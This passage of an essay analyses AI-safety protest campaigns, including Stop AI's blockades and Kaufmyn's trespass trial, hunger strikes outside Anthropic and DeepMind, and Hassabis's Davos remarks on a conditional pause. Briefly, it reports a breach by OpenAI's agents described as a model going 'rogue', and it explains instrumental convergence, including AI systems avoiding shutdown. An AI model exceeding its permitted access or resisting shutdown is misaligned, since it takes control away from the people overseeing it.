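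Lack of money is a serious weakness of the lawful route. PauseAI says it has built all this on $600,000 since 2023. Transformer reported that Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda. That is over 160 times PauseAI's figure.

Elmore has faith in elected government, and she objects to breaking the law and to letting companies decide the future. But she still blames individuals by name. In the same interview with Shapira, she called Joe Carlsmith, who had recently joined Anthropic, "a sellout", and she also criticised Daniela Amodei, one of the company's founders.

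Critics on the left are less confident that governments will help. The Loeb Center's *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy* (2025) summarises a report by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, which warned that power over AI was concentrating in a few companies. The institute urged activists to connect AI's harms with wider economic and labour struggles and to organise workers and communities, because the usual policy tools had produced little enforcement. It did not address the blaming of executives, but its argument counts against a campaign that dwells on Altman's character. His successor would inherit the same investors, data centres and market position, and protesters who focus on him may not question why anyone should hold so much power.

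A veteran campaigner for economic equality, writing in *The current AI strategic landscape*, sees a contest of the people and the experts against corporations and government. In the campaigner's experience such contests are "AT BEST slow going", and there is probably no time for that. Reichstadter was harsher, writing at the end of his fast that the companies flourished under the protection of "corrupt and inept governments", as Morgan reported. Someone who believes that has little reason to follow Elmore to Washington, and may think the only place left to protest is outside a company's offices.

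### The people whom attacks might drive away

Alexander's essay also explains most fully the fear that hostility will cost campaigners their allies. The leading companies had well-funded safety teams and gave them the latest models to study, and he thought "maybe we lose all these things" if safety advocates declared war. Most AI researchers outside the field were neutral or friendly towards it, but after a campaign against their profession they might see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. The companies were also willing to discuss stopgap measures, such as a common policy on publishing potentially dangerous results.

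Alexander was writing about hostility to companies, three years before Reichstadter sat down outside Anthropic. His reasoning probably applies more strongly to blaming individuals. An engineer can agree that her industry has bad incentives without feeling accused, but she may not want to work with people who treat her employer as a criminal. Some protesters have gone about that far. Transformer reported that in February 2025 a member of Stop AI jumped on stage at a conference of effective altruists, whose movement funds much AI safety research, and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer.

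Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that the damage would come instead from policymakers, who would hold reasonable experts responsible for the excesses of protesters. Few people outside the field can tell its factions apart, and shared funders make it easy for opponents to connect them. He accepted that a radical flank can help moderates when the public sees a clear difference between the two, but he doubted that AI safety groups could keep their distance. He also feared that an organised movement would discredit support that had arisen without it. In his account, 99 senators voted down a proposed moratorium on state AI laws because they believed the opposition to it was genuine.

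Leicht criticised movement-building in general, so his argument applies to Elmore's rallies at the Capitol as well as to fasts and blockades. He preferred narrow organisations that each speak for a definite group, such as the youth advocacy group Encode. He also argued that useful policy shifts too fast for a mass movement to follow. If campaigners had rallied around a training limit of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, he wrote, their demand would be basically unworkable by now. That is the first limit in Stop AI's proposal. Trazzi's conditional pause is less dated because it contains no technical threshold.

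Both men were predicting how researchers or officials respond when campaigners attack an executive by name, and neither had measured it. Alexander's fears depend on a friendship between companies and safety advocates that Elmore thinks was a mistake from the start. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* also questions the alternative of pressing companies and governments. According to the essay, even the cleverest policy that could pass under present political conditions would be like "a spiderweb trying to stop a Boeing 747", and campaigners must first make a pause politically plausible.

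### Institutions still act through people

PauseAI's plan relies on personal responsibility more than its argument about incentives suggests. The group wants to win over the public first and then give politicians "a feeling of responsibility" for starting treaty negotiations. Like the campaigns aimed at executives, it wants particular people to feel that they must prevent the danger, but it has chosen politicians, who can bind every company in a country at once and whom voters can remove.

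Trazzi had a practical reason for choosing an executive. He told the magazine Dazed that he had looked for a demand that would make the world better but was also "something [Hassabis] might actually do" within a couple of weeks. Hassabis could not deliver a treaty or a change in the economic system in that time. In terms of the formula, Trazzi chose a small concession that he thought he had a high chance of winning.

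Callender's fast in November 2026 combined the two approaches. Callender asked Anthropic to spend its money lobbying for a treaty, and has also urged Californians to call Governor Gavin Newsom and ask for a legislative session on RSI, according to Tom's Hardware. The replaceability argument mostly doesn't apply to the demand for lobbying. If Anthropic stopped training, its rivals could train more, but training more wouldn't cancel Anthropic's support for a treaty. Rivals could still lobby against the treaty.

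Legislators may also need a conflict with recognisable parties before they act. *Go Mobilize* says a few trigger events rapidly changed public opinion on GM crops and were crucial to Europe's turn towards regulation. On a smaller scale, Congressman Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the breach by OpenAI's agents. Lieu wrote in his press release that OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol model "recently went rogue". The release is quoted in the Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article hostile to the campaign for a slowdown, and the quoted passage doesn't mention Altman. A concrete event can evidently get a bill introduced within days without an executive to blame, though getting one passed is much harder.

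## Demonstrations, blockades and the criminal trial

PauseAI gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco office in February 2024. Because it keeps within the law, it could ask OpenAI's staff to stop working but couldn't keep them out of the building. Stop AI's founders wanted to keep staff out, and they directed their blockades at OpenAI as a company. They got a chance to question Altman himself only when prosecutors took them to court.

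### From the road to the front door

Stop AI began on 12 September 2024 by blocking the road in front of OpenAI's building at 1515 Third Street. Members then blocked the entrance to another OpenAI office, at 575 Florida Street, on 24 September and 21 October. These dates come from a notice Stop AI posted inviting supporters to the first trial, where Kirchner and Reichstadter were to answer for all three blockades. The trial was set for 6 January 2025, though the group expected a delay of a few weeks. KQED reported in December 2025 that both men were still awaiting trial.

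The notice also announced a plea of necessity, on the grounds that OpenAI was "building something that could kill everyone". So the two men already faced charges and had chosen a defence when the group returned to Third Street on 22 February 2025.

Kirchner told the crowd through a bullhorn that "this company should not exist" if it was trying to build something that it admitted could kill everybody. Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. He then locked a steel chain through the front door's handles, and he and several others sat down in front of the door. Neither man mentioned Altman in the remarks KQED quoted.

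Someone at OpenAI called 911 and asked for the protesters to be removed, although it was a Saturday and the offices were closed. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

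### The charges

Kaufmyn had retired after teaching computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. The District Attorney charged her with four misdemeanours, for which she faced up to a year in jail. The table gives each count, what the relevant section of California's Penal Code punishes, and the outcome.

| Count | Section | What it punishes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
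| Interfering with a business | 602.1(a) | Obstructing people doing business at premises open to the public, and refusing to leave when asked | Guilty, then dismissed by the judge |
| Trespass with intent to interfere with a business | 602(k) | Entering land in order to obstruct a lawful business there | Guilty |
| Unlawful assembly | 407 | Gathering with at least one other person to do something unlawful, or something lawful in a violent or disorderly way | Guilty |
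| Refusal to disperse | 409 | Staying at a riot or an unlawful assembly after a lawful warning to leave | Guilty |

The law behind the last count covers unlawful assemblies as well as riots. Prosecutors and reporters described the count as refusing to disperse "at a riot", which makes the protest sound more violent than it was. The District Attorney's own account describes people sitting in front of a door.

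KQED reported that the defendants, Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Kirchner, readily admitted having prevented OpenAI from doing business, and that they were going to court to draw attention to their cause. This left them little to argue except that the danger from AI excused their actions.

### Calling Altman as a witness

To make that argument, the defence wanted evidence from someone who knew OpenAI's work and had spoken about the danger. In November 2025 a man climbed onto the stage of the Sydney Goldstein Theater, where Altman was appearing with Steve Kerr, and said he had a subpoena for Altman. The audience booed. Altman didn't take the document, and staff led the man away, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Gets Served Subpoena Live Onstage*.

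The man who served Altman with the subpoena onstage was an investigator for the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event* describes as a city agency that represents criminal defendants who can't afford private lawyers. The incident looked like a stunt, and Stop AI claimed responsibility for it on social media. The office said that its investigators had already tried several times to serve the subpoena, both at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal. If that's right, they confronted Altman in public partly because the usual methods had failed.

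Protesters have also sought Altman out for reasons that had little to do with AI. Landymore mentions that activists marched on Altman's Bay Area home in July 2025 because he had supported President Trump and the "Big Beautiful Bill", which cut taxes and welfare spending.

Reichstadter nevertheless saw the subpoena as an accusation. He told KQED that because of the blockades, a court might hear Altman testify that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity". Altman was unlikely to say that about himself, and it was more realistic to hope that a lawyer would read him his past remarks about the risks and ask whether he still believed them.

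Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash the subpoena. On 21 November, Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge. Levy reported in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* that the same hearing moved the trial to 5 December. The court later postponed it again to 29 January. By the end of December the court had quashed the subpoena, and Kaufmyn's remaining hope of calling Altman depended on the necessity defence. His opinion of the danger from AI was relevant only if that danger could excuse the offence, since it had no bearing on whether she had sat in front of a locked door and refused to move.

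### What necessity requires

California's standard jury instruction on necessity sets out six things that a defendant must prove:

1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
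5. A reasonable person in her position would have believed the same.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency herself.

The prosecution normally has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, but here the defendant must show that each of the six is more likely true than not.

Kaufmyn could probably satisfy the requirement of sincere belief. At a press conference before the November hearing, she said she and her co-defendants saw "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", and she asked listeners what they would do if they believed the same. She was prepared to go to jail. She had also clearly not contributed to the emergency. Chaining the door of a closed office was much less dangerous than extinction, although a chain across an exit could trap people in a fire.

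The requirement of an emergency is harder to meet. Courts usually expect a harm that is about to happen, such as a fire or an assault, and one to three years is a long time by comparison. Kaufmyn's side answered that if a disaster becomes unavoidable long before it occurs, the emergency is the period in which somebody can still prevent it. Reichstadter made this point when he said that the companies were pushing everyone towards the edge of a cliff and that "no one knows how close that edge is". But that uncertainty also makes it hard to prove that February 2025 fell within that period.

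She also had to show that she had no lawful alternative, and this may have been the weakest part of her defence. The police had offered her one a few feet away, and PauseAI had protested lawfully outside the same company a year earlier. A defendant can reply that lawful protest wasn't an adequate alternative because it hadn't slowed OpenAI down. But Kaufmyn said after her sentence that it was City Hall's legislators who needed to stop the companies, and she could have lobbied them legally instead of chaining a door.

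It is also unclear what the blockade prevented. In the statement Landymore quotes, Stop AI described its actions as an attempt to slow OpenAI down. Locking a door on a Saturday could have delayed very little research, and it would not have affected a model already training in a data centre elsewhere. An expert could persuade a jury that advanced AI is dangerous without persuading it that a reasonable person would think the blockade necessary.

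American courts have rejected similar arguments from protesters. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court heard the case of a group that had disrupted a tax office in Tucson over American policy in El Salvador. It ruled that necessity can never excuse indirect civil disobedience, in which people break a law other than the one they object to. The court reasoned that the protesters always had a lawful alternative because Congress could change the policy. The ruling doesn't bind California's state courts, but its reasoning fits Kaufmyn's case closely because she had no complaint against trespass law and wanted governments to ban a technology.

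### What the jury heard

At the trial, Judge Michael Begert allowed the defence to call Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the best-known researchers to warn about advanced AI. Russell told the jury how difficult it would be to guarantee that future systems were safe, according to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*.

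IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) reported that the jury rejected Kaufmyn's necessity argument, which would mean that Begert let the jurors consider it. His exact ruling remains unclear. Testimony alone doesn't show that he allowed the defence, because a judge can admit evidence about a defendant's motives and still refuse to put the defence to the jury. If the jurors did consider necessity, they could have accepted everything Russell said and still convicted Kaufmyn because of the sidewalk.

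That spring, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set stricter limits on Russell's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its conversion from a nonprofit into a business. Musk had engaged Russell as an expert witness, but the judge barred testimony about extinction and said that Russell "can testify to the risks I've found credible", as NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reported. The two decisions don't necessarily conflict. Kaufmyn's defence depended on whether AI might kill people, but a jury could decide what OpenAI's founders had promised Musk without knowing that.

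### Verdict and sentence

The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts in June 2026. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters could "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Kaufmyn said the result surprised her after Russell's evidence and made her "disappointed in humans".

Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, told reporters that Begert had dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues", Gazetteer SF reported. Section 602.1 exempts people whose activities the state or federal constitution protects, which may explain why Begert dismissed that count but not the other three.

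The court sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven because each day served counted as two. The court also imposed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order. Kaufmyn had guessed before the trial that she would get about 30 days.

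She went to jail on 14 August. Although her group had turned to City Hall, that month she told the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to "regain your humanity". She evidently still blames the executives, though she may most want to persuade legislators.

Her co-defendants' cases had stalled. When Kirchner missed the hearing of 21 November 2025, Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. The next day Stop AI accused him of assaulting another member. He left the group around the same time and soon disappeared. Nobody in the group had seen him again by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened.

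Police arrested Reichstadter again outside OpenAI on 4 December 2025 for allegedly breaking an order to stay away from the building. He had announced on X the day before that he would keep protesting there. The county jail held him without bond, but by March 2026 he was free and marching outside Anthropic. Gazetteer SF described Kaufmyn as the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, so no jury there had heard the charges against Reichstadter by June. The outcome of those charges is unclear.

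### The marches and arrests of 2026

While Kaufmyn awaited trial, Trazzi's group drew much larger crowds without blocking anything. Nearly 200 people joined its march on 21 March, including former technology workers, researchers, and members of PauseAI and a group called QuitGPT, according to Futurism. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. The marchers addressed their demands to Amodei by name, then took similar ones to OpenAI and xAI.

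Another set of protesters gathered outside the federal courthouse every day during Altman and Musk's trial, with signs and props that criticised both men, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. One slogan was "AI: Either We Stop It or It Stops Us". The protesters had no part in the case, but it required two of the industry's best-known leaders to come to a public building with reporters waiting outside.

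On 11 July hundreds of people walked from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hunter's photographs in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (2026) include banners reading "AI is not inevitable" and "Stop the AI race", and a giant "Pause AI" banner held up below the bridge that joins OpenAI's buildings. None of these three banners names a person. Protesters abused Altman and Amodei in their chants, so someone who saw only the photographs would have thought the protest was against an industry.

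The march of 17 September drew only dozens, but it was on a Thursday and the two larger marches had been on Saturdays, so the lower turnout doesn't show that support had fallen. The organisers may have accepted a smaller crowd for a better location. Their route passed Anthropic's offices, next door to the Dreamforce technology conference. As Africanews noted, the conference had brought about 43,000 people to the city, and Altman and Amodei were among its speakers. Even so, the marchers addressed their requests to the companies' employees and City Hall. Trazzi explained that industry leaders had already asked the American government to regulate AI and been rebuffed, a belief that would give campaigners less reason to keep pressing those leaders.

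Students occupied OpenAI's Washington office on 10 August. Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, put the number of occupiers at more than 30 and said that police arrested 13 students for unlawful entry. Wilkins mentioned only the 13 whom police removed. Khan lists the students' concerns as jobs, water use, political influence and the power of large technology companies, but doesn't mention extinction or Altman among them. The students chose the office from which OpenAI lobbies the government, which suits a complaint about political influence better than a chief executive's home would.

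The last arrests of the year before Callender's fast came on 19 November, when Stop AI members sat down in front of Anthropic's doors on the day its shares began trading. Police arrested four people, according to KTVU. The protesters chose a date that mattered to the company and its new shareholders, not only to Amodei. Court orders may also have influenced their choice of building. Kaufmyn's order covers OpenAI's headquarters, as did the one Reichstadter allegedly broke, and neither would keep a protester away from Anthropic.

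### Publicity and the law

Kaufmyn said before her trial that she was "just focused on getting the message out", so it's fair to judge the prosecution partly by the attention it brought. Stop AI made national news with the subpoena in November 2025 and again when Kirchner disappeared, but the start of the trial drew almost no attention. About 20 members held a press conference on the steps of City Hall, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to respond to the group's emailed press release. Kaufmyn blamed the short notice, since the court had ordered her to appear only the previous Thursday, and said that many people were probably watching online.

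The verdict reached a larger audience, but in the prosecutor's words. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* described the chain, the lock and the offer of the sidewalk, and quoted Jenkins. It didn't mention extinction, superintelligence or Russell, or explain why anyone had chained the door. Stop AI had promised the first trial in history at which a jury of ordinary people would be asked about the threat of extinction, but most people who heard about the result would have thought the trial was about trespassing.

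Her seven days in jail served the cause better, because they got its argument into reports that an expert's testimony had not. IBTimes UK explained the ban she wanted and what Russell had told the court. Krueger, the researcher who had spoken beside her before the trial, suggested that people might one day call her the "Rosa Parks of AI risk". HRRC, the human rights group for which Khan writes, condemned the imprisonment and urged the authorities not to punish activists disproportionately. Democracy Now! told its national audience that she was believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI development.

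Krueger's comparison to Parks is too favorable to the blockade in one respect. Parks broke the segregation rule she was protesting, so anyone who heard about her arrest could see what was wrong with the law. Kaufmyn broke a trespass law that almost everybody accepts, and she had to explain separately what breaking it had to do with AI. The court in *Schoon* relied on the same distinction, which makes protests like Kaufmyn's harder to defend to the public as well as to a judge.

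The defendants lost nearly everything they had asked for in court. Their subpoena didn't get them Altman's evidence, and a San Francisco jury convicted despite hearing Russell testify. Kaufmyn has three convictions and can't go near the building she wants to protest at. The verdict does limited damage to later defendants because it doesn't bind other juries. Someone who blocks a door on a working day, with better evidence of an immediate danger, could still plead necessity.

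Begert dismissed the charge that Kaufmyn had interfered with a business, although few people will have heard about it. Both Khan and Democracy Now! later listed that offence among her convictions. The dismissal doesn't bind other judges, but it gives the next protester charged under section 602.1 an argument that has worked at least once.

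## The hunger strikes and whether executives answered

Between the blockade of February 2025 and his arrest that December, Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic for a month without eating and asked Dario Amodei to meet him. Within days, two more men were fasting outside Google DeepMind in London, and in November 2026 Elliot Callender began a new fast outside Anthropic. These fasts are a fair test of whether naming an executive gets an answer, because the strikers asked in public and anyone could see whether the executives replied.

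### How a fast puts pressure on someone

A hunger striker harms only himself, but the harm is visible and grows with time. The person he addresses could end it by granting a demand, so onlookers may start to hold that person partly responsible. Under early Irish law, someone with a claim against a man of high rank could fast outside his house, and the man forfeited legal rights of his own if he ignored the fast. No law obliges an AI executive to respond, so today's strikers depend on the public to blame executives who ignore them.

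An executive has a reason to answer a hunger striker if he expects the blame for staying silent to hurt him more than making the concession and encouraging future strikers combined. If Amodei met a hunger striker, other people with a grievance against Anthropic would learn that a hunger strike can get them a meeting.

A striker therefore needs a demand that the executive can grant without losing much, and an executive who minds being blamed. This makes companies whose leaders talk about safety better targets. Reichstadter may have chosen Anthropic for a simpler reason, since he was already awaiting trial over the blockades at OpenAI. The press also has to stay interested for weeks, because people won't blame an executive for ignoring a fast they have forgotten.

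Strikers must also decide how far they will go. When he began his fast, Denys Sheremet said he would stay outside DeepMind for "one to three weeks unless Google acts". The limit was sensible, but Google then knew how long it would have to wait. A striker who sets no limit puts more pressure on the company but risks dying for a concession as small as a sentence in a press release.

Prisoners on hunger strike have an advantage over people who fast on a pavement, because the prison is responsible for keeping them alive. Common Dreams' *Facing Imminent Death, Final Palestine Action Prisoner Ends Hunger Strike in UK* describes Umer Khalid, a 22-year-old activist held without trial, who ended his fast in January 2026 after the prison's governor, who had authority over his conditions, agreed to discuss them with him. The prison then handed over mail and clothes it had withheld and eased the limits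 on his visitors. Khalid also said that he had faced a choice in hospital between treatment and likely death, so the meeting may not have been his only reason for stopping. Reichstadter asked for a meeting too, which Amodei could have granted about as easily, but Anthropic was not responsible for keeping him alive, since he was free to go home and eat.

### The fasts of September 2025

Reports disagree about the dates, but the strikers' own accounts settle most of the differences. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, Reichstadter ate his last meal, a dinner of chicken and pasta, on 31 August and then took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. The Standard and Morgan both say he was outside Anthropic from 1 September. The Verge's *The hunger strike to end AI* gives 2 September, and reported that his chalkboard read "Day 15" on his 17th day without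 food. The Verge counted from his last meal, while the chalkboard showed the days since the vigil began. The reports therefore differ by one day on when he first sat down, but agree on when he stopped eating.

Reichstadter told The Standard that he would continue his fast until Amodei agreed to meet him. On the 17th day he told The Verge that he felt alright, if a little slower. He ended the fast after 30 days, which was 30 September by his count from 1 September. Morgan reported that Anthropic had not responded.

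In posts on X, Trazzi announced his fast on 5 September and called 9 September his fifth day. On Thursday 11 September, his seventh day, he wrote, "My hunger strike ends now, but the movement continues". He said he had fainted. Earlier that week he had told Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, that he was hungry and that climbing stairs tired him more than usual, but that he felt energised by the support.

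Sheremet, 25, had dropped out of a master's degree in AI because he decided that the main problem was companies racing to build human-level systems, not a technical one. He said in his own statement that he joined Trazzi in the London fast, and Waite puts his arrival on Trazzi's third day, 7 September. He fasted for 16 days, until about 22 September, which was within the limit he had set. Pulse's *AI Safety Activists Launch Hunger Strike at Google DeepMind* wrongly says that Sheremet led the fast from 5 September and that Trazzi joined briefly.

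Another fast took place in India at the same time, but its dates and exact demand are unclear. The Standard counted only the three men fasting in San Francisco and London.

DeepMind didn't reply to its two strikers either. Trazzi had published an open letter to Hassabis, and he wrote on X that a close colleague had passed it on, adding, "We can assume he's now read it." Some researchers from DeepMind and the nearby Meta offices came over to talk, but many others walked past looking at the ground.

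A lack of publicity is unlikely to explain the silence. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge all covered the fasts, and *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026) also lists The Telegraph and Sky News. That was a great deal of coverage for a protest by three people. But an article can make readers curious about a striker without making them angry at the executive he is addressing, and only that anger would have given Amodei or Hassabis a reason to speak.

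### Callender's fast outside Anthropic

Callender began posting daily updates on 23 November 2026, four days after Anthropic's shares started trading. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, reproduces Callender's post of 26 November, which Callender labelled day four. That count fits Pho's report that 2 December was the tenth day. Callender had demonstrated outside Anthropic and OpenAI in the preceding months.

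Callender openly hoped to win through bad publicity. In remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware, he said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for more than 40 days. Having just sold shares to the public, Anthropic may well care more about bad press than it did in 2025. On Thanksgiving, Callender and several supporters sat around a table laid with empty plates, which gave reporters something to photograph. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that a fellow protester, Sky Parker, had joined him for a planned four-day fast.

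TechSpot lists eight conditions, any one of which would end Callender's fast. Anthropic could meet two of them, by putting a warning on all its products under the heading "AI might kill everyone", or by halting all AI research, development and training and spending at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Governments could meet two more, by ratifying a treaty that halts AI development or by using executive powers to stop recursive self-improvement in the United States.

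The other four conditions would let Callender end his fast without a concession from anybody. He would stop if his health fell below limits he had set, if he found a better use of his time, if somebody produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, or if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours. These conditions make the fast safer but, like Sheremet's three weeks, also make it easier for the company to wait. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked about the protest.

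| Striker | Where | Dates | Length | What he asked for | Public reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter | Anthropic, San Francisco | 1 to 30 September 2025 | 30 days | Stop development, work to end the race, and a meeting with Amodei | None |
| Michaël Trazzi | Google DeepMind, London | 5 to 11 September 2025 | Stopped on day 7 | A public promise by Hassabis to pause if the others do | None during the fast |
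| Denys Sheremet | Google DeepMind, London | 7 to about 22 September 2025 | 16 days | The same promise | None during the fast |
| Elliot Callender | Anthropic, San Francisco | From 23 November 2026 | Day 10 on 2 December | An end to RSI, lobbying for a treaty, or a warning on products | None by 27 November |

### Which demands an executive could have met

Reichstadter made three demands, but Amodei had to grant only one of them, a meeting, for the fast to end. Passers-by couldn't have guessed that from the chalkboard, which read "Stop the Race to General Intelligence!" Most of them would have forgiven a chief executive for not closing his company at a protester's request, but they might have been less forgiving if they'd known that a half-hour meeting would end the fast.

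Rivals would also have carried on if one company had stopped unconditionally. Trazzi and Sheremet avoided this problem by asking for a pause only if other companies paused too, which Hassabis could have promised without giving up much. In his open letter, Trazzi specified that these included companies in China.

People forget the condition in a conditional demand, and Trazzi told Waite that many had misunderstood him. *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), an essay that Business Insider wrote up from a conversation with him, has a summary in which he urges Hassabis "to halt new model releases". A reader who saw only the summary would have thought that he wanted much the same thing as Reichstadter, and that Hassabis had good commercial reasons to ignore him. So the strikers lost some of the benefit of making a modest demand, because silence only looks bad when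 people know how little was asked.

Callender's main demand, that Anthropic "stop doing RSI", sounds narrower than either of these, because a company could in principle meet it by leaving the research to people while still training and selling models. But his written condition is much broader and covers all AI research and training.

Even the narrow version would need a definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI). According to TechSpot, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher, but that people were still better at choosing which experiments to run. Anthropic and Callender could disagree in good faith about whether it counts as RSI when Claude writes the code for an experiment that a person chose. Davis reported that Anthropic had told investors its technology had passed a threshold calling for precautions against RSI, but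 passing such a threshold doesn't mean a company has agreed to stop.

The product warning was Callender's most practical request. Anthropic could have published it in a day without waiting for a rival or a treaty, and it had already put similar warnings in its prospectus. But a warning in the app may lead customers to close it, whereas investors are paid for taking risks.

The label text would also be hard to write, because Callender wants it to explain instrumental convergence, the idea that the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being shut down, may be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Davis, a technology reporter, confused this with a different problem, that AI can reach its goals in unanticipated ways. Most customers will therefore need a longer explanation than a warning label usually has room for.

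Sloan praised the conditional pause as a demand that somebody could meet. Callender's demand for a warning and Reichstadter's demand for a meeting were at least as achievable, but all three demands went unanswered while the strikers were fasting. Making a demand that an executive can meet is evidently not enough to get an answer.

### What Hassabis said in Davos

Hassabis eventually said something close to what Trazzi and Sheremet had wanted. Bloomberg's Emily Chang interviewed him at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, about four months after Sheremet stopped fasting. Robert Wright described the exchange in his newsletter three days later, and New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes the passage at length.

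Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, "to give regulation time to catch up" and society time to adjust, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause too.

"I think so", he replied. He said he was on record about what he would like to see, and that he had always dreamed of researchers collaborating as AGI came close. He described an international institute modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the best minds would take the final steps together with philosophers, economists and social scientists. But he said a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

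The strikers had asked DeepMind to state that it would halt frontier development if the other major companies agreed to do the same. Hassabis said that he thought he would advocate a pause, which did not commit DeepMind to one. His condition was also harder to meet, because he wanted the whole world to accept common standards, while Trazzi's letter required only the agreement of the major companies in the West and China.

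Wright noted that AI safety advocates applauded the reply online, but he thought it "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expected the other companies to be willing soon. It was easy, but Trazzi had designed the demand to be easy, so the silence in September 2025 looks odd. If Hassabis could say this to a journalist without difficulty, he could have said it to the two men outside his office, though he may not have wanted anyone to think that fasting works.

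The organisers of the later marches at first treated the reply as good enough. According to a notice on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduced on a wiki page titled *Demis Hassabis*, the March 2026 march would skip DeepMind because Hassabis had "informally agreed to something like this in principle". By July, however, the marchers were outside DeepMind's San Francisco office too.

### Whether the fast produced the answer

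Hassabis answered after the fast, but the timing alone is weak evidence that he answered because of it. Similarly, Common Dreams reported that several of the Palestine Action prisoners had stopped fasting after the British government rejected a $2.7 billion contract for a subsidiary of the arms maker Elbit Systems, but a government can reject a contract for many reasons. The table presents a process-tracing analysis of Hassabis's reply.

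| What to look for | If the fast led to the reply | If it did not | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | A reply in September 2025, when silence was most awkward | A reply whenever someone happened to ask | No reply for four months, then an answer to a question |
| Hassabis's earlier views | Little interest in a coordinated pause before the fast | Similar views before the fast | Similar views, with doubts about how a pause would work |
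| The words of the reply | A mention of the strikers, or the commitment they wanted | Ideas he already held | His proposal for a CERN for AI |
| Where the question came from | Chang or a colleague took it from the campaign | Chang took it from the wider debate | Unclear |

The timing makes it less likely that Hassabis answered because of direct pressure, since a fast is meant to make it harder to stay silent, and by January nobody was fasting. He probably didn't delay on purpose to avoid seeming to give in, because "I think so" doesn't sound like an answer planned for four months. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) summarises the whole 26-minute interview, which covered robotics, Chinese competition, jobs and Google's board, and doesn't mention the strikers.

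Hassabis's earlier views are evidence against the idea that the fast changed his mind. In February 2025, seven months before Trazzi began his fast in King's Cross, Hassabis was already talking about the hazards of the AI race and said that people affected by a technology should have a say in how companies deploy it (Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). Well before that, he had spoken of pausing once AI entered a "gray zone" shortly before AGI.

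He has also been sceptical of a general moratorium. He has asked who would monitor it, and has argued that chips would keep improving during it, so that far more people would be able to build dangerous systems when it ended. His answer to Chang combines the hope with these doubts, and he told her himself that he was on record, so the answer can be explained without the hunger strike.

If the fast mattered, it was most plausibly by influencing Chang's question. Trazzi published a 22-minute documentary about the London protest on 8 January, twelve days before the interview, and her hypothetical included the same condition as his demand. If Chang or a producer had seen the film or read about the fast, Trazzi could fairly claim some credit for getting Hassabis to answer in public.

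But the condition is an obvious one to include. The usual objection to a pause is that rivals wouldn't join in, so any interviewer who wanted to get past it would ask Hassabis to suppose that they would. Wright also paraphrased that half of the question, so the close match in wording is partly his. Amodei also spoke in Davos of agreeing a pause with Hassabis, according to the organisers, and nobody had fasted outside Anthropic to get that promise. The similar remarks from two executives suggest that people there were already discussing a pause.

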